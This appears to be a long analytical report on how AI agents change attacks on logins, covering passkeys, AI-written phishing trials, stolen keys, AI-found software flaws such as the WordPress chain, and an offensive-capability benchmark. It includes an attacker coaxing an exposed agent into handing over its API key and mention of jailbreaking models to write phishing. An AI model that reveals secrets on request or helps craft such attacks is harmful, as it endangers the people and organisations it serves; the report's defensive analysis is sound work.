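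They concluded that criminals can phish every traditional form of MFA, including text and email codes, codes from apps or physical tokens, and push approvals. They found FIDO2 credentials as secure as traditional MFA, or more secure, against every common credential attack seen in practice. According to Authsignal, the paper's table marks all traditional MFA as "always vulnerable" to relay through a false site and all FIDO2 types as "never vulnerable". The "never" rating covers only the relay, which fails because of how the FIDO2 login works, not because it is difficult to carry out. The NCSC's press release, *Leave passwords in the past*, adds that passkeys are at least as secure as the strongest password combined with two-step verification, and generally more so.

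The NCSC considers large-scale attacks aimed directly at correctly implemented passkeys unlikely, because attackers can't easily reuse or relay a FIDO2 login. This is the finding most relevant to AI agents, whose main expected advantage is repeating attacks with little effort.

A common objection to passkeys is that Apple, Google and others copy them between a user's devices, so a criminal who takes over the user's Apple or Google account might get all of them. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *「不完全な実装でも多要素認証よりマシ」 パスキーの“よくある懸念”に英国NCSCが回答* (2026), reports the NCSC's reply that most people already synchronise their passwords, and some their authenticator apps, in the same way, so the strength of the login to that account is what matters. This reply is good for somebody choosing between a passkey and a text code, but weaker for a power company's administrators, who could use a hardware key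 that never releases its private key. A synchronised passkey doesn't qualify for NIST's highest level.

According to @IT, the NCSC found that passkeys protect people better than the best traditional MFA even when services set them up with some flaws. But the NCSC's paper compares how the methods work and doesn't count hijacked accounts, so it doesn't show how many break-ins switching to passkeys would prevent. Nearly a third of the breaches in Verizon's count began with a software flaw, and switching might have made no difference to those.

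The paper is also about individuals. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC does not yet recommend passkeys for business applications, partly because many organisations run old systems that can't use them. Some of those organisations run critical systems.

### Why persistence doesn't wear down a control

*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* (August 2026), an essay from the security company TrustedSec, makes a broader case for controls of this kind. "Noclip" is a video-game cheat that lets a player walk through walls, and the essay argues that AI gives attackers no similar way through security controls. A login system still rejects a token that doesn't meet its policy, and a program that the operating system blocks still doesn't run. A better prompt doesn't create a network route between machines that have none. Rate limits and lockouts also work at machine speed. AI can write a very persuasive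 message, but that won't make a FIDO2 device release a credential.

A control that makes an attack impossible stops both people and agents, however many times they try. If it only makes success unlikely, it may stop a person but fail against an agent, which can make many more attempts. For example, if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a person who tries a hundred times has one chance in 10,000 of getting in, while an agent that tries a million times has a 63% chance.

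A login also makes flaws in the software behind it harder to exploit. TrustedSec points out that an attacker can test a public web page as often as they like, but needs a credential, a network route or an earlier break-in to reach a flaw behind a login. So an agent may find hundreds of flaws in a utility's internal software and be unable to reach any of them.

TrustedSec heavily qualifies the argument, though, because almost no organisation has one consistent barrier. Most have about fifteen years of overlapping products, with exceptions for old software, half-finished projects, and rules that one department enforces while another only logs violations. TrustedSec thinks AI makes the gaps cheaper to find, because a model can keep testing, work out why an attempt failed and try another way long after a human tester's budget has run out. Most attempts will still fail, but at a lower cost to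 the attacker.

The essay gives no figures on how many organisations have such gaps. Its main example is a researcher who used AI agents to find a flaw in WordPress, the website software, that let an attacker in without logging in. This shows what persistence can do, but it is weak evidence of how often organisations enforce logins unevenly. Verizon's snapshot of cloud administrator accounts with MFA switched off is better evidence of that, and it supports TrustedSec's qualification.

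### Gaps around a strong login

Account recovery is probably the most common gap. A user who loses their only device has to get back in without the passkey, so the service needs another way to verify their identity. An attacker may then be able to take over the account by getting into the mailbox that receives a recovery link, or by answering a help desk's questions over the phone.

The same problem arises when a user adds a passkey but the service still accepts the old password and text code, because an attacker can use the weaker login. According to the NCSC's press release, just over half of active Google users in the UK have registered a passkey, but that figure doesn't show how many have turned off the alternatives.

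MFA is harder to add to old systems. An industrial controller from the 1990s may accept only a short password, or none. The operator can put it behind a gateway that requires MFA, which works as long as every route to the controller goes through the gateway. A forgotten modem that still has its factory password would let an attacker bypass it.

Programs also have to log in. A nightly backup job can't approve a login on a phone, so it uses a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account's password or key often sits in a file on the server, and the account may have wide permissions because the job has to read everything. Anyone who can read the file can log in as the program. Operators can reduce the danger by accepting the account's logins only from certain machines or by issuing it credentials that expire within hours.

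MFA checks the user at login, and for the next few hours the service accepts a session token alone. A criminal who copies the token from an infected laptop needs neither the password nor the passkey. @IT reports that the NCSC also wants services to guard against cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker run their own code inside the genuine site's pages. A passkey is tied to the genuine site's address, so it doesn't stop an attack that runs on that site. TrustedSec recommends token protection, which can tie a token to one device so that a copy fails elsewhere.

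An agent's advantage probably differs between these gaps. Agents are well suited to the tedious work of searching several thousand accounts for the one administrator account without MFA, but copying a token from a laptop requires first getting access to the laptop.

### The mathematics under a signature

Passkeys depend on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone publicly knows, infeasible to reverse. Most use an elliptic curve called P-256. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everybody starts from the same public point, *G*. The private key is a secret number *d* of about 256 bits, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*, which is *G* added to itself *d* times. Repeated doubling lets a phone compute *Q* in only a few hundred steps.

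Working back from *Q* to *d* is called the discrete logarithm problem. For a well-chosen curve, the best published method takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points. P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so the attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers each performing a billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years.

RSA, the other widely used system, relies on factoring being hard. Its public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and an attacker who finds the primes can work out the private key and sign as its owner. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge in about ten days on thousands of powerful chips. RSA-2048, whose product is 2,048 bits long, takes tens of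 billions of times as much work by the standard estimate for the best published factoring method, so the same chips would need on the order of a billion years.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People trust the two systems because mathematicians have tried for decades to break them and failed. The login argument assumes that no attacker has enough computing power to forge a signature. That assumption depends on which methods are known, and a better method can make it false even if computers get no faster. The billion computers would still need 40,000 years to break P-256 with a hypothetical method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but only two weeks with one that took 2⁸⁰.

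### The weaknesses found in late 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered ways to weaken some of the cryptographic algorithms on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed and an ordinary software fix will not remove them. The companies told the US government but did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

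Britain had confirmed the discovery two days before. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026, The Record) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. Whitehouse learned of it from the US through classified channels and would not name the algorithms. He saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

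Anthropic's papers of 30 November cover a separate matter, a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. According to Head Topics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, running the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

Press reports suggest that the later announcement concerns elliptic-curve algorithms rather than RSA. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the research told the Financial Times that it had not broken RSA-2048. Head Topics relays an NBC News report that the research sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break two elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519, and left RSA unaffected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred much the same from the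 wording of a US National Security Agency advisory. But Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

These accounts are second-hand, and Prince may only have been urging caution. But companies' later actions also point to P-256. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from it, according to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (thezvi). Outside a small group, nobody knows how weak the curve is. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) argues that it probably offers significantly less than the 128 bits of security people had counted on, but notes that no public paper shows how much less. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly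 could with enough computing power. This fits the official statements, since a method can be a real advance and still need too much computing power to use.

### What the findings change for logins

Nothing reported so far changes what a criminal can do against a passkey login today, even with a rented AI agent. The method is secret, and there is no public case of a forged login. OpenAI and Anthropic are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

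If the reports about P-256 are right, though, passkeys are more exposed than older methods in one respect. An attacker who could break the curve with little computation could calculate a user's private key from the public key and sign any challenge, without deceiving the user or touching the device. Services have had less reason to guard public keys than passwords, because until now a stolen public key was useless.

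The check on the site's address could fail too. A browser checks that a site is genuine using its certificate, which a trusted company has signed. The Straits Times lists website certificates among the things at risk if RSA were broken, and the same would apply to certificates signed with a broken elliptic curve. An attacker who could forge a certificate and divert the victim's traffic could present a false site at the genuine address, and the victim's device would sign the login challenge as usual.

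Long random passwords and app-generated codes don't use elliptic curves, so breaking elliptic curves wouldn't make them easier to guess. But they travel over encrypted connections, as session tokens do, and an attacker who broke that encryption could read them. Whitehouse says that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. That helps keep passwords and tokens secret in transit, but the figure doesn't measure how many sites or passkeys use post-quantum signatures.

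Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms will take years in some places. The NCSC gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. A phone or browser can get new algorithms in an ordinary update, but equipment with a long life is harder to change. A controller in a power station may accept new firmware (its built-in software) only if the maker has signed it, so a forged signature would serve an attacker much as a stolen password would. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants owners of the most sensitive US systems to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures, because some devices can't change their signature method after purchase and the owners may have to replace the hardware.

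AI companies and states would probably be the first able to use such a weakness, because they have the unreleased models and the computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic warn that laboratories outside America are also doing this research. Their findings are still the clearest case so far of AI weakening part of the argument for login protections. In most other attacks AI helps people get around the login check, but here it found a weakness in the mathematics that some checks may depend on.

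## Stealing logins and deceiving the people who hold them

Attackers rarely need new mathematical methods to get past a login, because they can get a valid credential from someone who has one. Once they have it, its length and randomness no longer matter.

Criminals get credentials by sending the owner a deceptive message, infecting the owner's computer with malware that copies saved logins, buying logins from other criminals, talking a help desk into issuing a new login, or finding a key that a programmer left in a file. AI makes each of these easier to some extent. Nearly all of them still depend on someone having made a mistake, possibly years before the attack.

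### The largest trial of AI-written phishing

A phishing message can be generic, with the same text for everyone, or personalised, which security specialists call spear phishing. Personalised phishing used to take much more work than generic phishing because somebody had to read about each victim before writing to them. A language model can now do both the reading and the writing. The victim still has to click and then type a password or approve a login, and victims who log in only with a passkey have no password to type.

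*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested personalized phishing emails written by language models on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Given only an employee's email address, the program searched the web for it and downloaded the first five pages it found. Small language models then picked out facts about the person, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible false sender and wrote the email. The researchers checked the emails before sending them and removed only four.

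For comparison, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 randomly chosen employees, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each person. The generic emails were a password-reset message adapted from earlier training and a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Email | Sent to | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
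| Personalised, written by the researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The researcher's click rate was 2.4 times the AI's. Only 24 people clicked on the researcher's emails, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above 10%. However, the researcher was a phishing specialist. A criminal of middling skill is more likely to send everyone the same template, and the AI's personalised emails clearly did better than the template.

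Personalisation by AI probably raised the click rate by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found nothing, and these people may have clicked less for other reasons, such as rarely using their accounts. The team also sent generic emails to 600 employees who did have an online presence, and about 6% of them clicked (3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the subgroup). Compared with that rate, the click rate for personalised emails was closer to double.

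Other features of the trial probably held the AI back. The university had warned its staff about the exercise a week before it began. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran on the team's own hardware. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the team work, predicts that stronger models will get more clicks. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's 24.2% as an upper bound on what such models could achieve, but there is no obvious reason why seven minutes of one person's work should be the limit.

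The employees with the most information online were the least likely to click. Only 6.3% of them did, compared with more than 12% of the others who received personalised AI emails. The team attributes this to the models paraphrasing long profiles and drifting from the facts, which made the emails vaguer. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to a coworker's name and a shared project. Each extra level raised the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from lowest to highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the percentages don't carry over to a real inbox. But both studies suggest that personal details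 help the attacker only if they are right, and a current model would probably get fewer of them wrong.

### Older trials and a vendor's series

An often-cited earlier result put AI level with human experts at phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial with 101 participants in four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked on arbitrary phishing emails. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had touched up. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between the experts and the AI. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much larger trial with about 9,000 employees of an American university. According to Czybik and colleagues,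 its AI-written emails could match those written by people, but the emails were not personalised.

The claim that AI has overtaken human experts at phishing comes mainly from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. SecurityWeek reports that Hoxhunt's AI emails were 31% less effective than those of its human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) notes that the click rate on the human-written emails fell from 4.2% to 2.25% over those two years. The rate for the AI emails was 2.78% in March 2025, slightly lower than in 2023. So the AI took the lead because people clicked less on the human-written emails. Everyone in the data had taken Hoxhunt's training, and they may have learned to recognise the human experts' style.

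*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers. It gives no rate for human-written emails, so the result does not show that AI writes them better than humans do.

None of these trials used a model from late 2026. They suggest that a phishing message written by AI is already more likely to fool its target than a mass-mailed template, but it is still unclear whether it works as well as one written by a specialist.

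### More clicks per message, or more messages

The difference in cost is much larger than the difference in click rates. In the German trial, the program wrote 4,010 emails on one graphics processor, each taking about 45 seconds and costing about three cents. At a click rate of 10%, that is about 30 cents per click. Assuming a fairly low wage of $20 an hour for the researcher, each hand-written email cost $2.33 and each click nearly $10. The researcher got about two clicks an hour and the program about eight, and an attacker can double the program's output by renting a second processor.

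How much this helps depends on how many people the attacker can usefully write to. The table uses the trial's click rates to estimate the chance that at least one recipient clicks, assuming recipients decide independently.

| Email | 1 recipient | 20 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 4% | 57% | 98% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
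| Personalised, written by the researcher | 24% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who can use any employee's account at a large water company gains little from AI, because a free phishing template sent to a hundred people will almost certainly get a click. This may be one reason phishing's share of breaches has hardly changed. AI helps more when the target has only a couple of dozen employees whose accounts would be useful. If only one engineer can log in to the pumps remotely, the attacker would do better to hire a human specialist.

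AI personalisation also helps an attacker who wants accounts at thousands of organisations. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Criminals seem to be using AI more. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports that AI-generated phishing attacks rose 14-fold late in 2025, although this figure again comes from Hoxhunt and doesn't measure how many of the attacks worked.

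Spam filters offer little protection against individual messages. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. They note that filters can do better once a campaign reuses a detail such as a sender's name, so sending more messages also gives defenders more to recognise.

All of these trials counted clicks or similar responses rather than stolen logins. Some people who click will close the page without entering a password.

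### Impersonating staff to a help desk

A help desk that believes a caller's story may reset an employee's password and enrol the caller's phone as the second factor. The caller needs a convincing manner and a few facts about the employee, such as their job title and manager's name. An agent can collect these facts with little effort, and with a synthetic voice it could call many companies at once. But the attack works only if the help desk accepts answers that a stranger could have looked up.

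People probably won't recognize an AI caller by voice alone. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to recordings of scam calls and judged whether each speaker was human. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They often mistook AI recordings with deliberate hesitations and breathing for humans, and flat human voices for AI. But they were only judging recordings, not handling password reset requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI can get through a live identity check.

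*Aegis* (2026) offers a little evidence that people are still better at this kind of deception. It tested attacks on an AI voice agent acting as a help desk. The attackers were either synthetic voices or three human volunteers, each with ten turns of conversation. The humans got past the identity checks more often, apparently because they improvised better. But three volunteers are far too few to settle the question, and the results may not apply to help desks staffed by people.

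AI seems to do well when it has longer to win someone's trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied scams in which criminals befriend their victims over weeks of text messages. For seven days, 22 people chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. They trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human partner. The sample is small and the setting was friendship rather than office work. Still, an attacker could use the same approach on an engineer, and an agent can keep up hundreds of such friendships at once.

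An organisation can make a caller's persuasive skill largely irrelevant if its help desk always hangs up and rings back on the number in the employee's file. An impostor then has to control that phone as well.

### Malware that copies logins, and the market for them

An infostealer is malware that searches an infected computer for saved passwords and session tokens and sends them to its operator. The tokens are often more useful than the passwords because they work without a second factor.

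The operator first has to get the program onto the computer, usually by having the victim install it. The security company EclecticIQ found a campaign in March 2026 aimed at people who wanted Google's and Anthropic's AI coding tools. The attackers manipulated search results so that false download pages appeared above the real ones. In other attacks, on cryptocurrency companies, a group that Google suspects of being North Korean posed as recruiters with AI-generated profile photos. AI made the recruiters easier to invent, but the attackers still needed a person to run their code. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), they invited people to bogus online meetings and got them to run "diagnostic" scripts.

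Some victims have their logins stolen without doing anything unusual. A criminal group called TeamPCP has tampered with software on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, the public libraries from which programmers download components. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the group uses this access to plant programs that steal cloud and developer credentials. A programmer can lose their credentials by installing a component they have used for years, and any mistake may have been the maintainer's.

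TeamPCP sells what it steals or shares it with extortion gangs. This division of labour is common, and it spares buyers from needing any talent for deception. A typical hacker can already buy most of what an agent could offer at this stage for a few hundred dollars per account. An agent is more likely to help with sorting. Somebody has to search a large haul of stolen logins for the one that belongs to a power company, and a language model can recognise it from an unfamiliar server name or an engineer's job title that a simple keyword search would miss.

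Criminals also steal access to AI. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. Help Net Security describes underground shops that resell access to leading models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Victims have received bills of more than $100,000 for a single day. These thefts matter for the comparison with human hackers because Google considers the price of good models one of the main obstacles for criminals, and an attacker with a stolen account can run agents through many failed attempts at the account holder's expense.

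### Keys that programs use

Programs such as the nightly backup job can't use MFA the way people do. Many identify themselves to other programs with an API key, a long random string sent with every request, or with a token that works similarly. Nobody could guess such a key, but it is often the only thing the service checks.

Biometric Update reports a warning from NIST that fixed API keys and long-lived bearer tokens do not prove the identity of whoever presents them. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it. A thief who has a person's password may still be asked for a second factor, but a stolen key or token of this kind works immediately and may keep working for years if nobody replaces it.

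Keys leak because programs need ready access to them. A programmer in a hurry may paste a key into code that a colleague later publishes. Deleting the key afterwards may not help, because the tools that track changes to code keep the old versions. Other keys sit in configuration files that servers expose to visitors by mistake. In both cases someone has already made the mistake, so the attacker doesn't have to deceive anybody.

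Agents are well suited to finding and using keys and passwords left in code. Ordinary scanners can already find many keys, since some providers give theirs a recognisable format. An agent can also read the code around a key, work out which system it opens and try it there. It can do the same with passwords that scanners would overlook for lack of a special format.

Attackers can also persuade an AI agent to reveal the access keys it holds. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, left an agent's control page exposed to the internet. According to Biometric Update, an attacker found the page, asked the agent for the key to its AI provider, and got it. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR valued at about $600,000.

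### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In the second quarter of 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to steal credentials from others. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the case that September in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* and suspects that the attacker wanted money.

The attacker made the initial break-in and supplied an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, and instruction files that the agents used as playbooks. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the attacker planned, built and carried out the whole campaign in less than six hours. Several agents worked together to scan for vulnerable systems, harvest credentials, fix technical problems and keep switching between internet addresses, all without manual intervention.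 The traffic came from the victim's cloud account, so it appeared to come from a legitimate business. The attacker obtained thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says that this speed and scale usually indicate a larger group with more resources. That seems plausible. Criminals have had scanners for decades, but people had to write the programs that connect them, watch for errors and fix whatever broke. Here the agents did that work. Nobody has run the same campaign without AI, though, so the time saved can only be estimated. The number of credentials is also hard to interpret without knowing how many still worked and what they gave access to.

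Google found a second operation on a separate server that its owner had left exposed. The server ran a system called Recon and held files of instructions and notes for AI agents. Shortly after Google detected it, the exposed directory became a working dashboard for sorting, checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Checking is useful to a thief because stolen credentials stop working when their owners change them.

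Google contrasts Recon with ordinary infostealers, which search only the computers they have infected. Agents can look for a vulnerable server, break into it and add its keys to the collection, but they may not have gathered all 23,800 secrets this way.

In the same report Google said it "has not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. This is compatible with the six-hour campaign, because a person had broken into the cloud account, chosen the goal and supplied the playbooks. Diario TI's *Google detecta agentes de IA capaces de automatizar el robo masivo* reads the statement more narrowly, as meaning that no autonomous system had both discovered zero-days and used them on real targets. Either way, the statement was out of date by November. Help Net Security reports that by then Google had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation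 of software flaws with no human involved.

### What stolen keys do to the login argument

The login argument applies only to an agent that doesn't have the secret, and stolen keys make that less certain. A company whose few hundred employees all use passkeys may still have several thousand keys for its programs. If it has 5,000 keys and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one leaks that year is over 99%. Many keys don't open anything important, so a leak isn't always a disaster, but an agent has time to try every leaked key and find the ones that do.

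An attacker with the backup job's key could copy the customer database even though employees log in with passkeys, because a request with a valid key doesn't require a passkey.

Operators can make stolen credentials less useful. According to Biometric Update, NIST wants the credentials that AI agents use to be issued as needed, restricted to one recipient and valid only for as long as the task requires. A key that expires in an hour is useless to a criminal who finds it in last year's code. The time limit does less to stop an agent that is already on the server and can use the key within seconds of finding it, so the restriction to one recipient matters too.

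## Software flaws that let an attacker skip the login

An attacker who can't guess, buy or steal a credential may still get in through a software flaw. Exploiting these flaws was already the most common first step in the breaches Verizon studied, and AI agents have become very good at finding them.

### How a program can fail to ask for the password

A login protects only the parts of a program that check for it. Suppose a water company's billing site answers requests at several hundred addresses. One shows a customer's bill, another changes a bank account, and another lets staff download the whole customer list. Before doing any of these things, the program should check that the request carries a valid session token and that the user has permission. Then a programmer adds an address that sends the customer list to a new phone app, and forgets these checks. The login page still rejects wrong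 passwords, but anyone who sends a request to the new address can get the list without logging in.

An attacker can also get into a program that has every check in place. The program has to read a request before it can identify the sender, so some of its code always runs before the login. If that code mishandles a badly formed request, the sender may be able to run commands on the server. The code that checks a request may also interpret it differently from the code that carries it out, so a harmful request can pass the check. Programmers write exceptions too, such as a rule that one particular machine needs no second factor, and an attacker may be able to imitate that machine.

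Security researchers call a flaw "pre-authentication" if an attacker can use it without logging in. The worst ones allow remote code execution (RCE), meaning the attacker can run their own programs on the server. Strong passwords and passkeys make no difference here, because the program never asks for them. The login argument is still right about how hard the login is to pass, but it doesn't apply to these attacks.

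### Searching code by trial and error

An agent looking for a flaw usually works on its own copy of the program. It reads some of the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the download function never checks who sent the request. It writes a request that would succeed if the hypothesis were true, sends it to the copy, and reads the response. If the request fails, the agent works out why, then either adjusts the hypothesis or discards it, as it does with most, and reads other code.

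Human researchers work in much the same way, and older tools automate only parts of it. A fuzzer feeds a program many malformed inputs and checks for crashes. A static analyser compares the code with known patterns of error. Both may miss a forgotten password check, since it causes no crash and the code around it looks normal. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that language models are better suited to such flaws because they can infer what the programmer meant the code to do and identify where it does something else.

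More computing power helps an attacker search for software flaws far more than it helps them guess passwords at a live login. NIST's limit on wrong guesses is the same however many computers the attacker has, but on their own copy of a program, attackers can run as many tests as their computers can handle without anyone seeing the failures. A failed test can also reveal something about the code that improves the next test, while a wrong guess at a random password rules out only that password. Once found, a flaw works on every reachable machine that runs the same version in the same way.

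Repeated runs raise the chance of success, just as attempts on many targets do. If each run of an agent has an independent 1% chance of finding a usable flaw, 300 runs will find at least one about 95% of the time. But extra runs don't help if the program has no usable flaw, or none that the model can recognise. Runs of the same model also tend to try the same approaches, so extra runs probably help less than this calculation suggests. The attacker also needs a copy of the program to work on. If the program runs only on its owner's servers, the agent has to test it there, where the owner can notice and block the agent.

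### The WordPress flaw found for $25

The website software WordPress has more than 500 million installations by most estimates. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for a flaw in it. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes how Kues gave the model a clean copy of the code and had it run up to four agents at once for at least six hours. Kues adapted the instructions from a prompt OpenAI had published after the model solved a well-known mathematical problem. The instructions required a flaw that would work on a typical site, because in Kues's experience models sometimes meet the goal only by assuming settings that hardly anyone uses.

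The agents found a way for a visitor with no account to read a WordPress site's database. WordPress accepts several requests in one bundle and checks them all before carrying them out. A bookkeeping error in that code let WordPress check one request and then carry out another. Kues didn't quite believe it, so he set up a fresh site on a remote server and asked the model for the administrator's email address. It produced the address within a couple of minutes.

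Reading the database did not give control of the site. Kues first thought of stealing passwords or reset tokens from it, but WordPress stores only hashes of them, so a strong password would still have protected the administrator's account. In about four more hours, the model found a way to combine several unrelated WordPress features so that the software created a new administrator account, without anyone having to crack a password. Finding the whole chain, now known as wp2shell, took just over ten hours and used about $25 of a $200 subscription.

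Kues is certain that no researcher could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI, and needed the next day to work out what the model had done. Nobody has tested this, but Kues finds such flaws for a living and is in a good position to judge. The $25 is a weak guide to the usual cost because it covers only one run that worked. TrustedSec points out that someone else could aim the same model at the same code and find nothing. Even so, if brokers really pay $500,000 for an exploit like this, one success in 20,000 runs would cover the computing bill.

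According to Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, the bookkeeping error arrived with WordPress 6.9, and the full attack works only on versions 6.9 and 7.0. TrustedSec is therefore only partly right to treat the case as proof that twenty years of scrutiny had missed a bug that was there the whole time. People had much less than twenty years to spot it, and fewer than 500 million sites were at risk. Tenable also credits a second flaw in the chain to three other researchers. The result is still unusual. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls it the first critical flaw of this kind in the core of WordPress in nearly a decade.

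A typical hacker would probably not have got this far alone in July. Kues chose the target, recognised the importance of the first finding, and asked whether it could lead to full control. Kues thinks models still handle such decisions poorly. But they take much less training than writing the exploit did.

### A criminal exploit for two-factor login

Criminals had probably used AI in a similar way some months earlier. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that well-known criminal groups were planning a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular open-source tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web browser. The exploit skipped the tool's second login factor. A programmer had hard-coded an assumption of trust that contradicted the rule that every user must present a second factor.

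Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and build the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. The script contained textbook-style explanations, detailed help menus and a made-up severity score. These signs are good evidence that AI wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have spotted the flaw and had a model write the code. SiliconANGLE (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, which is a little stronger than Google's wording.

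The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. It let that person skip the second login factor, which is valuable to criminals because they can buy passwords cheaply. The attack doesn't seem to have got far. Google says it may have prevented the exploit's use by discovering it early, and SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered. The tool's maker has since issued a fix.

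### GPT-6 Astra against real systems

Single discoveries don't show how often a model succeeds. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built a benchmark to measure this. The company's *FrontierCyber* explains that each challenge gives an agent a real system to attack, such as a phone, a database or a web service, with its normal defences where possible. The agent gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and a fixed budget. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agent where to look. The agent succeeds if it retrieves a hidden value that only a working attack reveals. Some challenges use old versions with known flaws, so a success doesn't always mean the agent found a new flaw.

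Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as a model released only a couple of months earlier. Its successful runs would have cost substantially less at the same price per token. It found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker who can connect to the server run commands on it.

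The difficulty bands are less reliable than the totals. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular has to predict the difficulty before any model runs, because nobody knows in advance what flaws a real system contains. Its predictions seem to have been rough.

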